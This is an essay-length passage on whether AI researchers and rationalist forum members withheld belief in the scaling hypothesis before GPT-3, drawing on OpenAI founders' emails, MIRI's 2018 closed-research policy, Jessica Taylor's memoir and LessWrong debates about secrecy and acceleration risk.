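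Sutskever's email as a whole is nearer to the weak form of the hypothesis than that passage suggests. He wrote that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas", such as how to make a system curious, or how to get it to use what it knows about one thing to learn another. He wanted hardware mainly to help researchers find those ideas, whereas in Amodei's memo compute itself makes the model intelligent. Sutskever had noticed that breakthroughs tended to come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose their train of thought if they wait longer. A faster computer would therefore let them try ideas that used to take too long to test.

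Sutskever expected that in as little as four years an overnight experiment would use enough compute for general AI, given the right algorithm. He thought finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments with programs competing in simulated worlds. He also predicted that by mid-2020 robotics would be "completely solved", AI would have proved a long-standing open theorem, and AI systems would consistently win programming contests. None of these happened on time. He also predicted convincing chatbots, and that prediction was closer. He expected OpenAI to completely solve adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool a network) by the end of August 2017, but it didn't.

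These misses matter for judging the silence because they show that insiders only partly knew what was coming. Sutskever was right about the direction and about the need for enormous spending, but anyone who read his email in 2017 would have expected household robots before GPT-3.

That reader would also have expected more progress from game-playing programs than from language models. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had a "credible path" to general AI through self-play, in which programs improve by competing against copies of themselves. He cited Dota and AlphaGo and did not mention language models. In an update that December, two months before GPT-2 came out, soon-to-be chief executive Sam Altman put language after Dota and robot hands. He hoped that within a year OpenAI could generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot.

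### Who wrote that compute might be enough?

One email from early 2018 comes much closer to the strong form. Its sender "strongly" suspected that computing power would be necessary "and possibly even sufficient" for general AI. To the sender, progress seemed to come mainly from compute, data and infrastructure, because the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. The sender also thought new algorithms did little without scale.

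Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left for Tesla in 2017, wrote this email, though people sometimes treat it as OpenAI's own view. Court documents list him as the sender on 31 January 2018. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman a few hours later with the words "Andrej is exactly right."

Karpathy was arguing that OpenAI couldn't afford to compete with Google and should attach itself to Tesla, his employer. His claim about compute supported that proposal, which is a reason for some caution, although he had no obvious need to go as far as "sufficient". He also argued against openness on commercial grounds. He wrote that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free", because a company with more hardware can copy an advance and run it at scale.

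### What OpenAI published in the same years

OpenAI was much more open about compute than these emails might suggest. In November 2017 Amodei told an audience of national security specialists in Washington that specialised chips would speed up OpenAI's research and help it build more powerful systems. In May 2018 he and Danny Hernandez, of OpenAI's Foresight team, published "AI and Compute". Hernandez later discussed the team's work on AI progress at length in a public interview, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*.

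OpenAI's charter, the statement of principles it released in April 2018, also said that OpenAI published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. This was Sutskever's position from 2016, without his remark about recruitment. Two weeks later Shivon Zilis, an adviser to both OpenAI and Musk, passed on news from Altman that the Dota program was improving so sharply that people at OpenAI worried general AI would arrive sooner than they had thought.

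Even OpenAI staff's timelines for general AI were public before GPT-3, so forum readers could have known about them. In February 2020, three months before the GPT-3 paper, *MIT Technology Review* published the journalist Karen Hao's *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*. Hao reported that employees voted every year on when general AI would arrive, and that half of them expected it within 15 years.

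The article also contains the strongest evidence that OpenAI hid research on scaling. The Foresight team had been testing how much existing algorithms would improve with more data and compute, and the results strengthened the leaders' belief in their strategy. According to Hao, OpenAI kept the results private for roughly six months because it saw them as its main competitive advantage, and told employees and interns not to reveal them. It then released them quietly in January 2020 as the scaling laws paper by Kaplan and colleagues, after other researchers had already posted similar findings.

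### Safety, competition or habit?

The evidence favours competition as the reason OpenAI delayed publishing its scaling laws. Hao was reporting before GPT-3, so hindsight can't have shaped her account, and safety would be a strange reason to hide a result for six months and then publish it in full. Hao was also a critic of OpenAI's culture. TNW (2020), summarising her investigation at the time, quotes her description of a lab "obsessed with maintaining secrecy" and equally concerned about its image and its employees' loyalty. But concern for image is compatible with a competitive motive, and OpenAI could have had both without anyone thinking the results were dangerous.

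Sutskever's emails to a funder discussed hiring, budgets and an exclusive deal for faster chips, details that hardly any company would make public. OpenAI's founders did share their confident case for short timelines with potential backers, while forum readers had to infer it from charts. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that general AI might arrive within ten years, and that many of those people wanted to invest.

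Brockman also told Musk, "We don't encourage paper writing", by which he meant that OpenAI didn't measure itself by papers, not that it kept its research secret. He was responding to a chart that showed Google far ahead of other institutions in papers submitted to a conference. In the same email, he said he wanted OpenAI to keep other companies "honest and open" by setting an example.

Safety was a more serious motive for Amodei. According to a 2026 profile in The Information (translated in *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面*, 2026, on the Chinese news site 凤凰网), he wrote early OpenAI memos on computers with no internet connection so that nobody could hack them remotely. The profile says that in 2018 he began pushing OpenAI to check papers for information hazards before publishing them. He worried that a rival country might learn of a major advance, or break in and steal one. Most of OpenAI's staff shared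 their work in company-wide channels and a shared code repository, but his safety team, and later the group that built GPT-3, kept much of theirs private.

A former OpenAI executive told the same outlet that in 2019, before anyone had finished training GPT-3, the safety team feared it might amount to general AI. The executive said this fear delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by months. If so, some insiders took scaling far more seriously than even Branwen did at the time. But the story comes from one unnamed person speaking years later, who was evidently annoyed with the safety team and compared it to a priesthood. It is also somewhat at odds with Amodei's memory of being 50/50 that year.

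This evidence doesn't settle why the memo stayed private. Amodei was willing to keep research secret, and he may have printed this memo at home and handed it out like the others. But its argument was no longer much of a secret by 2020, and he went through it on a podcast in 2026. If he had withheld the memo only as an information hazard, he would have had little reason to keep doing so after that. He most likely wrote it for colleagues and never decided to publish it, as with most office memos, though it may contain details he still considers sensitive.

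Amodei has given a different reason for his low profile. In the 2023 interview he said he wanted to protect his independence of mind, and worried that seeking an audience's approval would affect how he thought. That's a reason to stay off social media, but it has little to do with a technical memo from five or six years earlier. He has since become much more outspoken. In Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, he says that as powerful AI has got closer, he has wanted to talk about rapid progress "more forcefully, more publicly". So he was holding back to some extent before, but he doesn't say he was afraid of giving other people ideas.

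The AI safety community called that fear "acceleration risk", which Hao defines in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*, as the risk of setting off a race between companies or countries that makes AI arrive sooner. She writes that scaling laws began at OpenAI as a safety project, and that many people worried about AI catastrophe later felt the company had twisted such work into the opposite of what they wanted. But she also writes that Amodei wanted to speed up the development of AI while slowing its adoption. In 2018, according to the profile, he proposed that governments and companies should get access to OpenAI's general AI only if they respected democracy and human rights, but other managers rejected the idea. His secrecy seems to have been mostly about who would control the technology.

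Fear of speeding up AI is a poor explanation for what Amodei kept to himself. From 2018 to 2020 he led the capabilities research that produced GPT-2 and GPT-3, and he co-wrote the scaling laws and GPT-3 papers. Those papers gave OpenAI's competitors measured scaling curves and a working example, which were far more useful to them than a memo saying that compute mattered.

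## Who in the rationalist community held back, and how good is the evidence?

OpenAI probably withheld its scaling results for six months because it had competitors. Most people on the rationalist forums had nothing to sell, so if they kept quiet, fear of speeding up AI is a more likely reason. There is good evidence that some of them did hold things back for that reason, but nearly all of it concerns technical ideas for building safe AI or private timelines, and very little concerns the belief that bigger neural networks would be enough.

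Withholding research, expecting AI soon and having a view about scale don't have to go together. A researcher could refuse to publish a theorem and still say openly that deep learning was heading for general AI. Someone could also expect AI within ten years because the whole field was moving fast, without having any view about scale.

### An early norm about sharing research

The clearest early statement about withholding research is from May 2013. A reader of Yudkowsky's LessWrong post *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) had gathered that he considered a lot of MIRI's work too dangerous to describe in public. In the post, Yudkowsky asked how an AI should treat a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, suggested an answer and invited readers to criticize it. The reader liked the post and gave MIRI five dollars, hoping to encourage more descriptions of the problems its researchers were working on.

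Yudkowsky almost certainly wrote the reply, since it goes on to discuss whom MIRI might hire. He said that not much was being held back, and that as far as he knew no present-day knowledge was imminently dangerous. The purpose was to give "friendly AI" projects, which try to build AI that is safe by design, a long-term advantage over projects that only want to build general AI. He thought they could never get this advantage if they shared every line of research that was not yet dangerous.

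People who keep quiet about an idea don't necessarily think it is dangerous, because they may be trying to protect a safety project's lead. Suppose a project makes ten discoveries that are each harmless alone but together are enough to build a powerful AI. If it publishes the first nine because they are harmless, it will be only one step ahead of its rivals when it makes the tenth. To get a larger lead, it has to keep quiet about discoveries that pose no danger yet.

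One reader doubted that the plan could work, because people can hide a small trade secret but not a large body of knowledge they are still developing. The reader also recalled what Harry says about plausible deniability in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and wondered how it applied when Yudkowsky told people whether dangerous knowledge existed. The question was fair, since anyone with a dangerous secret would have a motive to deny it.

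Someone then asked how much money MIRI would need per article to make sharing its harmless research worthwhile. The reply was that $100,000 a year would probably pay for a full-time writer, if MIRI could find a suitable one, but that writing things up was hard and "The issue is almost never danger". Years later, a member of MIRI's communications staff also blamed its poor communication of its research partly on the difficulty of the job, and partly on deliberate secrecy.

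The exchange is good evidence that a norm of holding back research existed by 2013, because the participants were describing the situation at the time. But they were discussing MIRI's own research and didn't mention neural networks. Yudkowsky doubted in those years that neural networks were the way to general AI, so he probably wasn't hiding the scaling hypothesis.

### MIRI's closed-by-default policy

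MIRI turned the habit into a policy five years later. On 22 November 2018, Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, announced in *2018 update: our new research directions* that most of MIRI's results would now stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Other staff wrote some of the text. The policy was public, and Bensinger (2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong the same day in *On MIRI's new research directions*.

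Much of what MIRI was now keeping private came from a research programme it had started the year before, alongside its older mathematical work. Its researchers were looking for a new basis for machine learning that people could understand and control from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that trains neural networks. They built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell. Soares said that MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon, and wrote that it was not particularly focused on deep neural networks. This part of MIRI's private research was therefore an attempt to do without the technology that the scaling hypothesis is about.

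Soares gave five reasons for the policy, and only the last two involve dangerous ideas. The first three were that MIRI was in a hurry, that its half-formed thoughts wouldn't be much use to outsiders, and that its researchers would work faster if they didn't have to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. The fourth was that the researchers worried an insight about safety might help someone build more capable AI, and they had found that they thought more freely when they could stop worrying about this. The fifth was that the policy let them share an idea with colleagues first and decide later whether to make it public, even when a fear about it turned out to be silly.

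Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain the worry about capable AI. Interval arithmetic does calculations on ranges instead of single numbers. A program using it might store the square root of two as "between 1.41 and 1.42", so the range always shows how large the rounding error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but doesn't speed them up, so whoever discovers it can safely publish. Probability theory contains no method for recognising a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares could not tell in advance which of the two MIRI's results would resemble. He thought it could take a long time to find out, so he favoured delay.

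MIRI had already tried secrecy on a small scale. It set up closed rooms and retreats where everyone understood that no idea would get out, except perhaps with everyone's active support and after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". Researchers, including Soares, had noticed themselves flinching away from new ideas because they hadn't yet worked out what else those ideas might lead to. They reported that their brainstorming went further in the closed rooms.

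MIRI was sometimes cautious even about very abstract work. One example is logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, as saying that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to make sure the result wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although it involved no practical engineering.

Soares announced no rule against MIRI staff saying publicly that AI companies only needed bigger networks, although an organisation that worried about logical induction might well have discouraged it. He was fairly open about the possibility himself. He pointed out that evolution had produced human intelligence with no understanding involved, and feared that people might reach general AI in the same way, through "huge amounts of gradient descent". He also wrote that many people at MIRI found short timelines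 at least plausible, though they disagreed a good deal about this.

He also considered the case in which deep learning was "already on the brink of AGI". He thought MIRI's insights would then be less likely to influence capabilities research, so publishing them would be less risky. The more someone at MIRI believed that existing methods would soon be enough, the less this risk justified hiding MIRI's results, so it is hard to see the policy as a cover for a belief in scaling.

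MIRI's staff also continued to give opinions in public. In *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017), MIRI told donors that its overall view of the situation had changed and pointed them to public essays explaining its new views. It also published a rough collective estimate that put medium-to-high probability on general AI not having arrived by 2035. In November 2019, a year after the policy began, a MIRI researcher took questions on the EA Forum and said that, as a rule, colleagues would not check the answers first. The researcher may have avoided certain subjects, but MIRI would probably not have allowed this if it had forbidden its staff to express views on AI.

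Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism from outside. He said these drawbacks were why MIRI hadn't closed its research years earlier. One sceptic on the forums listed more mundane reasons why an organisation might publish nothing, such as having produced nothing publishable, or enjoying the feeling of having exciting secrets.

### Jessica Taylor's account

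The main testimony about private timelines comes from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she described her time there and her contact with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely connected organisation that ran workshops. She recalled someone at an early 2017 conference mentioning a "short timelines bug" going around. Apparently a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. By her account, the leaders of both organisations also came to expect AI sooner, and MIRI became very secretive about its research.

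Part of this secrecy was about technical work. Taylor says MIRI told her and other researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

She also says someone discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real conversation about this among rationalists would make AI come sooner. She remembers people trying hard to convince her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract.

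Taylor, however, thought that AI was probably not coming soon. By her account, people were trying to talk her out of this view around the time she was facing pressure not to write about the subject. Silence on the forums may therefore have hidden some sceptics as well as people with short timelines. Taylor later published forecasting work similar to the post she had in mind, and invited readers to judge how dangerous it was.

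Taylor left MIRI in 2017, and in November 2018 Soares described the decision to close MIRI's research as recent, so Taylor must be describing earlier rules. Soares wanted researchers to talk freely to each other in private, while Taylor remembers barriers between colleagues. Both accounts could be accurate if MIRI had several secret projects, each with its own small group, or if it relaxed the rules after she left.

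Readers argued at length about the rule against asking. One thought it was nuts, because MIRI's researchers presumably understood the dangers of AI better than almost anyone and would do better work if they could talk to each other. Others compared it to classified government work, where people learn only what they need to know, to limit how much each person could leak.

Taylor replied that the rule protected almost nothing, because it only hid who was working on a secret project, and nobody could reconstruct an AI technique from that. MIRI could have let people say they had a secret project without saying what it was. She concluded that such a bad rule must have had another purpose, such as controlling people by isolating them. Her criticism is convincing, but her conclusion goes well beyond it, since organisations adopt clumsy rules for many innocent reasons.

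Another reader had the impression that many researchers could have said more without breaking any rule, but liked staying quiet because it was simpler than keeping track of what was allowed. Taylor answered that the rule she described was mandatory. Even so, if the reader was right about a few people, MIRI's secrecy could have spread to subjects it was never meant to cover, and someone might have avoided posting about scaling without ever deciding that the topic was dangerous. However, an outside researcher whom MIRI funded wrote that the policy had no direct effect on them, and that they published the vast majority of their work and mostly kept back undeveloped ideas.

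In a comment, a former colleague gave a different version of some conversations with Taylor and remembered regular misunderstandings in the period before she left. In one, the colleague had said "we" to mean humanity, and Taylor had perhaps taken it to mean MIRI. Taylor thanked the colleague and added a link from her essay to the comment.

In the most popular criticism of Taylor's essay, Scott Alexander wrote that she had left out important information about what caused her severe mental health crisis in late 2017. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor reported that her essay's score had fallen from above 200 to 61, while Alexander's comment had reached 382. Many readers evidently thought he had discredited her. But the cause of her illness has little bearing on whether MIRI had told its researchers not to ask about each other's projects. The people who debated that rule mostly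 argued about whether it was sensible, and took it for granted that it had existed.

The story about the blog post is less secure, because it depends on Taylor's memory of what someone told her at least four years earlier. One reader found the reasoning so implausible that they asked whether anyone believed it. At least some people had taken it seriously, since LessWrong users debated in 2019 whether to keep timelines secret. Taylor also said that this kind of pressure is hard to complain about while it is happening. If she is right, the forum archives from 2017 would contain few complaints whether the pressure was common or rare.

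### Who kept quiet about scaling itself?

Taylor's essay is about timelines and secrecy, and she doesn't say that anyone asked her to keep quiet about scaling. The most direct admission of that is in *Just Pivot to AI*, an EA Forum post written after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *Just Pivot to AI* argues that the scaling hypothesis remained a secret in practice long after the proof was public, because important people still didn't believe it. It gives the example of Facebook's AI researchers, who it says needed ChatGPT to convince them.

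While this lasted, the author considered it "extremely risky" and very unethical to do anything that might win more people over. Any cool AI project might have done so, and the author had therefore promoted the hard line "absolutely do not work on AI". By the time of the post, the author thought the secret was out and an arms race had begun, so there was little left to protect and people might as well work on AI and try to steer it in a good direction.

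This author did hold back because of scaling itself, but the post is weak evidence about the years before GPT-3. The author mentions trying for years not to contribute to the problem, but doesn't say when those years began. At least some of them came after May 2020, since the author worried about people who remained unconvinced when the proof was already public. The author also thought that informal versions of the scaling laws were known well before 2019, but didn't say who knew them or claim to have known them. The post is mainly about avoiding projects, although the same principle would rule out writing a persuasive essay. If the author argued for the hard line in public, old posts or comments might show when those years began.

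Evidence from closer to the period comes from the LessWrong reader who worried in July 2020 that Branwen was encouraging other companies to compete with OpenAI. The reader wrote this about two months after the GPT-3 paper, so hindsight can't have played much part. But the reader was still writing after GPT-3, and was worried about somebody else's comment.

A forum writer later recalled people betting on the scaling laws of 2017. This account is second-hand, and if the bets were financial, those people had an ordinary selfish reason to keep quiet. Amodei believed in something close to the scaling hypothesis before 2020 and kept his memo inside OpenAI, but he most likely never meant it for the public.

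None of these people clearly says that they believed in the scaling hypothesis before 2020 and kept quiet about it for fear of speeding up AI. Only *Just Pivot to AI* may describe such a case. None of them gave that reason at the time, either. The statements from before GPT-3, in the 2013 thread and MIRI's 2018 announcement, are about technical research.

More people may have kept quiet about scaling than have admitted it. Some may see no reason to bring it up now, and others may have told only their friends. Old emails and chat logs would be better evidence than new recollections, because anyone who now claims to have known about scaling in 2018 is also claiming to have been right. A message dated 2018 explaining why the sender wasn't going to post about scaling would be stronger evidence than several such claims.

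## Was the case for silence sound?

In July 2019, ten months before GPT-3, LessWrong users argued openly about secrecy in response to "The AI Timelines Scam", an essay by Jessica Taylor, who had left MIRI two years earlier. The commenters who defended secrecy were discussing dangerous technology in general. But their arguments also apply to scaling, and what happened after GPT-3 gives some evidence about how good those arguments were.

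### The 2019 debate

Taylor thought people had strong incentives to say that human-level AI was close, whether or not it was. One incentive was money. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his project would simulate a human brain within ten years, and it received 1.3 billion euros but never did so. Taylor distrusted secrecy for a similar reason. She had explained to someone that many of the reasons for expecting AI soon were secret, because they would help people build it even sooner. The person replied, in her paraphrase, "Wow, that's a really good lie!", since nobody could disprove it.

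The LessWrong user Vaniver, who worked at MIRI but stressed that he was writing only for himself, defended some of this secrecy. If a researcher explains that they expect AI soon because technologies X and Y might fit together neatly, anyone who reads the explanation can try combining them. Vaniver compared this to physicists openly discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible, which he thought would have had real harms. A good physicist's hunch that a bomb would work is useful to anyone deciding whether to fund one.

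He admitted that a researcher who keeps the idea of combining X and Y secret won't hear about it if others have already tried and failed. But he thought private discussion could bring out facts like this, and he wasn't convinced that public discussion would do much better.

Another commenter agreed that spelling out a promising combination was risky, but listed four drawbacks of having no good public discussion of timelines. Safety researchers are more likely to be wrong, and so to do less relevant work, if no outsider has checked their reasoning. They waste effort because each of them has to work out the same arguments and guess whom to trust. They also find it harder to build the common knowledge that groups need to coordinate, in which everyone knows what the others believe and knows that the others know it. Finally, the field loses credibility with outsiders, including other AI researchers.

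As a compromise, the commenter proposed that a researcher could publish a probability distribution for when AI will arrive and say how much of it rests on technical views that will stay private. For example, they might give a 10% chance by 2025 and 50% by 2040, say that 60% of the reasoning was private, and explain the other 40%, such as how long comparable technologies had taken. Competitors would learn almost nothing from those percentages, but other safety researchers could plan around them and argue with the public part of the reasoning. The proposal was sensible, and a believer in scaling would have had very little to lose by following it.

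The same commenter pointed out that people are usually wrong about how AI will reach human level, and that publishing a wrong idea gives nothing away. Vaniver mostly agreed. This argument is a good reason for someone with only a theory to worry less about publishing it, but a weaker one for someone with unpublished measurements, as OpenAI's staff had in the second half of 2019.

Finally, the commenter cited a precedent from about twenty years earlier, when people worried about AI had to decide whether to publicise the idea of an AI that improves itself and rapidly becomes far more capable. Publicising it might have encouraged someone to build one. The commenter thought publicising it was clearly right, and it is hard to see how a field of AI safety could have existed otherwise.

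### Details, strategy and Alice's problem

Taylor granted that people often have good reason to hide the technical details of a dangerous technology, but she thought it was unwise to hide strategy, which in this debate included views about when AI would arrive and what to do about it. She argued that if it's good for interested readers to have more accurate beliefs about strategy, public discussion will help on balance, even if a few discussions do harm. Anyone who thinks those readers should have less accurate beliefs needs a very good argument, or the readers can reasonably suspect that person of not acting in their interest. Taylor added that countries spy on each other partly to avoid the arms races and pre-emptive strikes that come from not knowing each other's plans. She allowed that it might someday be right to stop discussing some topics publicly, but she didn't think it was yet.

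The scaling hypothesis falls on both sides of this distinction. It is strategy because it is a forecast about when AI will arrive, but it is also a short set of instructions for a laboratory: buy hardware and enlarge the network you already have. Someone who uses it to explain why their timelines are short can hardly avoid giving the instructions too.

One commenter made a similar point with the Space Shuttle. The US government said the Shuttle would save money, but the figures didn't support that. As the commenter told it, Soviet planners concluded that the Shuttle must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready. If such a use had existed, they might have found it by asking what the Americans knew. The commenter meant this as a warning that strategy reveals details, but it's also a warning about secrecy, because an unconvincing cover story made the Soviets curious. A laboratory that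 buys thousands of GPUs while saying nothing about scaling likewise gives observers reason to wonder what it knows.

Another reader, who had no connection to MIRI, imagined a researcher called Alice who correctly believes that a topic is dangerous. If her reasons depend on the dangerous material, she can't explain her silence without revealing it. To others, she looks just like someone bluffing to gain status. If people treat her as a bluffer, they punish her for what she knows, and she may feel pressure to reveal it. The reader worried that this pressure would also affect the quality of her research.

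Taylor replied that Alice has other options. She can argue from historical or hypothetical cases. She can also tell Carol, whom she and her critic Bob both trust, and Carol can tell Bob how dangerous the information is. If Alice refuses to do any of this, Taylor thought, she might still be right, but that is unlikely enough that her reputation should suffer. A commenter doubted that generally trusted people like Carol existed. Taylor answered that Carol needs only Alice's and Bob's trust, not everyone's.

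This division of the burden seems fair. Alice owes her critics some evidence, but she doesn't have to reveal the secret. There is no sign that anyone who believed in scaling before GPT-3 tried an arrangement like Carol's.

### When can silence help?

Keeping quiet about an idea slows AI down only if some listener lacks the idea, could act on it and wouldn't soon learn it anyway. Useful ideas do sometimes go unused for years. In about 2014, one LessWrong user thought that existing image methods would probably work on music, because a song's frequencies can be treated as a picture. The first similar paper this user knew of came out in 2018. But the user wasn't sure that a post in 2014 would have changed anything, since the idea might have been bad or readers might have ignored it.

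The people who lacked the idea of scaling were mostly not the people who could act on it. A typical forum reader couldn't spend $5 million on a training run. Google could, and its researchers had access to the same published error curves and compute charts as everyone else, but most of them didn't believe in scaling.

A forum post is a hard way to convince people of an idea. In a later LessWrong argument about whether safety researchers should publish, one researcher said that AI laboratories have far more ideas than they can use, and that their staff learn to ignore an idea unless it comes with strong evidence or a respected name. The researcher concluded that the valuable knowledge is which ideas are correct. They were arguing about a post whose author took the opposite view, writing that if a ship has 85% sailed, nobody should help it get to 87%, and that nearly all ideas about AI should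 be kept among trusted people.

The author is right that small effects count. If an essay had a 1% chance of persuading a leading laboratory to start scaling two years early, the expected effect would be 1% of 24 months, or about a week, which is a lot for one essay. But the essay's benefits count too, and the estimate is too high if another laboratory is already ahead of the one the essay persuades.

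The most direct claim that forum talk sped up AI comes from a 2021 exchange about Taylor's memoir. One LessWrong user thought that discussion of short timelines had some influence on scaling laws research, and through it on how aggressively OpenAI enlarged its models. The user gave no details and still thought the public discussion had been worth it. The first step is plausible because OpenAI's founders read these sites. A Slate Star Codex essay prompted Sutskever's 2016 email about openness, for example. But Amodei traced his belief in scaling to speech recognition experiments at Baidu, not to anything he had read on a forum.

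Another user in the exchange thought that merely saying "timelines are short" was harmless. They thought explaining why could be risky if the explanation relied on an obscure idea, or on a well-known idea that few people accepted and for which the writer had new evidence. Their example of a well-known idea was the scaling hypothesis. They doubted that another LessWrong post would persuade a company leader who had seen GPT-3 and was still unconvinced. The first user, who had said earlier that most AI companies still weren't taking scaling seriously, agreed that one more discussion would make little difference, but thought that all the discussion together had mattered enough for people to weigh the downsides carefully.

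### How fast did the idea spread?

GPT-3 tested how quickly rivals would act once they had seen scaling work. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen counted 152 days from GPT-3's release to 26 October 2020 and found that nobody had announced a comparable model. Leaving aside designs that use only a small part of the network at a time, nobody had even passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's model from that February. Branwen thought that rivals had the money, hardware and people, but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He described OpenAI as a start-up betting on an important truth that was still a secret, although OpenAI had published the evidence. Sutskever had similarly said that in the early days of deep learning the ideas already existed, but people lacked the conviction that they would work with enough data and compute.

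Five months is a short time, though. A company that decided in June to copy GPT-3 would have had to assemble the data and hardware, train the model and write it up by October. Branwen expected few organisations to change their approach and thought an arms race unlikely. In a note dated October 2025, he added the answer "Roughly, yes" to the passage where he had asked whether GPT-3 would start one.

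In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier (2022) identified nine models similar to GPT-3. He found that access to compute was a significant barrier to developing them, and that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up their development. According to *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, another part of the same study, developers at first built these models mainly by making small changes to existing methods, and none released their models publicly until May 2022, when OPT-175B, an open copy of GPT-3, came out. In the same month, Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that scale was now "merely entry-stakes" in work on language, vision and reinforcement learning.

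So rivals took between five months and two years to follow. Cottier's emphasis on compute doesn't fit perfectly with Branwen's on conviction, but both can be right, because the small groups that believed in scaling couldn't afford it and the big companies with enough money needed convincing.

### The secret of the bomb

Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener on the atomic bomb. Wiener thought that the one secret worth keeping had been that a bomb was possible, and that the Americans revealed it by using one. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer works on it differently, and "is already some 50% of his way toward that answer". Once the bomb had been used, Wiener expected capable scientists anywhere to need only a few more years.

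A defender of silence can argue that if OpenAI's rivals lacked only conviction, a persuasive essay might have supplied it, even without new data. The writer would then have given them the most valuable help available.

But Wiener was talking about the bomb, which proved by demonstration that such weapons were possible. A LessWrong post in 2017 could only argue that large networks might be enough. The people who had something like Wiener's secret worked at OpenAI, and they published it. Five months after GPT-3 came out, no one had announced a competitor, so a pseudonymous post would probably have had much less effect.

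A weaker version of the argument for silence is still sound, because people sometimes act on ideas they aren't sure of. In 2019 Amodei gave scaling only about a 50% chance of working and pursued it anyway. An essay that persuaded one rich sceptic of the same odds could have led to another GPT-3, which would then have convinced everyone else.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect, in ways that both strengthen and weaken the case for silence. Edward Teller recalled a conference at Princeton in March 1939 at which physicists discussed whether an atomic weapon was possible and whether to work on it secretly. Niels Bohr said that separating the right kind of uranium would mean turning the whole country into a factory. When he later visited Los Alamos, he told Teller that the Americans had done just that. Very few governments could act on the secret, however well they understood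 it. At today's prices, training GPT-3 cost about 1/4,500 as much as the Manhattan Project, so far more organisations could have acted on a tip about scaling. That makes silence more valuable, but also harder to maintain, because any one of those organisations could discover by accident that scaling works.

Silence can attract attention too. In 1940 *Scientific American* ran an article called "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", which told readers to stop worrying about atomic bombs and get some sleep. People were worried partly because some scientists had stopped talking about them. Britain's bomb project had already begun. On a much smaller scale, Shane Legg's silence made LessWrong readers wonder in 2015. An unknown forum user can stop posting without revealing anything, but has less influence to withhold.

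### Did OpenAI raise the risk?

How much silence could achieve depends on how much difference one laboratory makes. In the summer of 2020, LessWrong users debated whether OpenAI was making the world more dangerous. One thought that OpenAI sped up progress but made it smoother, because spending as much as possible on compute now leaves less room for a sudden jump later. Another objected that this works only if returns diminish before someone reaches general AI.

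A third user thought that OpenAI mattered less than Branwen supposed, because other companies were already building larger models without it. Nvidia had trained its large model practically as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built an even larger one to test some software. The user thought such companies would keep enlarging their models because bigger ones worked better, whatever the companies believed about general intelligence, and that OpenAI was a few years ahead at best.

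Branwen answered that a few years decides who gets there first, and is a large part of the time left if general AI arrives by about 2028, as some expect. He suggested as a rough rule that a group will try scaling only when its resources multiplied by its fanaticism exceed some threshold. (He wrote the inequality the wrong way round, and a reader queried it.) As compute gets cheaper, the same budget buys more of it, so a group needs less fanaticism to try. He thought this explained why nobody built AlexNet until a researcher could do it with about $1,000 of hardware.

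The rule gives a rough estimate of how long silence could delay the first attempt. Branwen cites an estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance halves every 16 months. Taken literally, the rule then implies that if silence halved everyone's belief in scaling, it would delay the first attempt by 16 months. A five-year delay would require cutting belief to about a thirteenth of what it would otherwise have been. The first attempt comes from whichever well-funded group is most convinced, so that group's belief matters, not the average person's. By 2018 OpenAI was convinced enough to start, and from then on silence on the forums could do little except slow down its competitors.

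That might still have been useful, since more competitors can make a race more careless. But the user who had played down OpenAI's lead thought that about two years would make little difference to safety research, and would rather OpenAI built general AI in 2024 than someone else did in 2026. According to one forum account, many people at OpenAI similarly thought that who built dangerous AI, and how, mattered more than a small change in the date, which they believed depended largely on hardware and outside research. They also expected little useful safety work to happen so far in advance.

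An older LessWrong post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, disagrees on this point. It argues that if people can do anything now about the risks of superintelligent AI, then OpenAI makes things worse, because people should learn how to give an AI the right goals before they rush to make it more powerful. Readers who think early safety research is valuable should therefore care much more about a two-year delay, and have more sympathy for silence, than readers who think most useful research has to wait for more capable systems.

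Neither side could easily say what would have happened without OpenAI. A former MIRI employee raised the same problem about MIRI, pointing out that the answer depends heavily on whether the staff vanish with the organisation or find jobs elsewhere. Several of the people who made GPT-3 soon left to start Anthropic, and one forum user guessed that they had matched GPT-3 internally by the middle of 2021. They took their knowledge of how to scale with them, which no policy about forum posts could have prevented.

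### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, gave the most careful defence of openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). ARC Evals, a team that tests whether AI models are becoming dangerous, had asked him for his views. He wanted the team to publish its tests, its results and its opinions of what models could and couldn't do, even if this led companies to invest more. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times the harm from speeding up AI.

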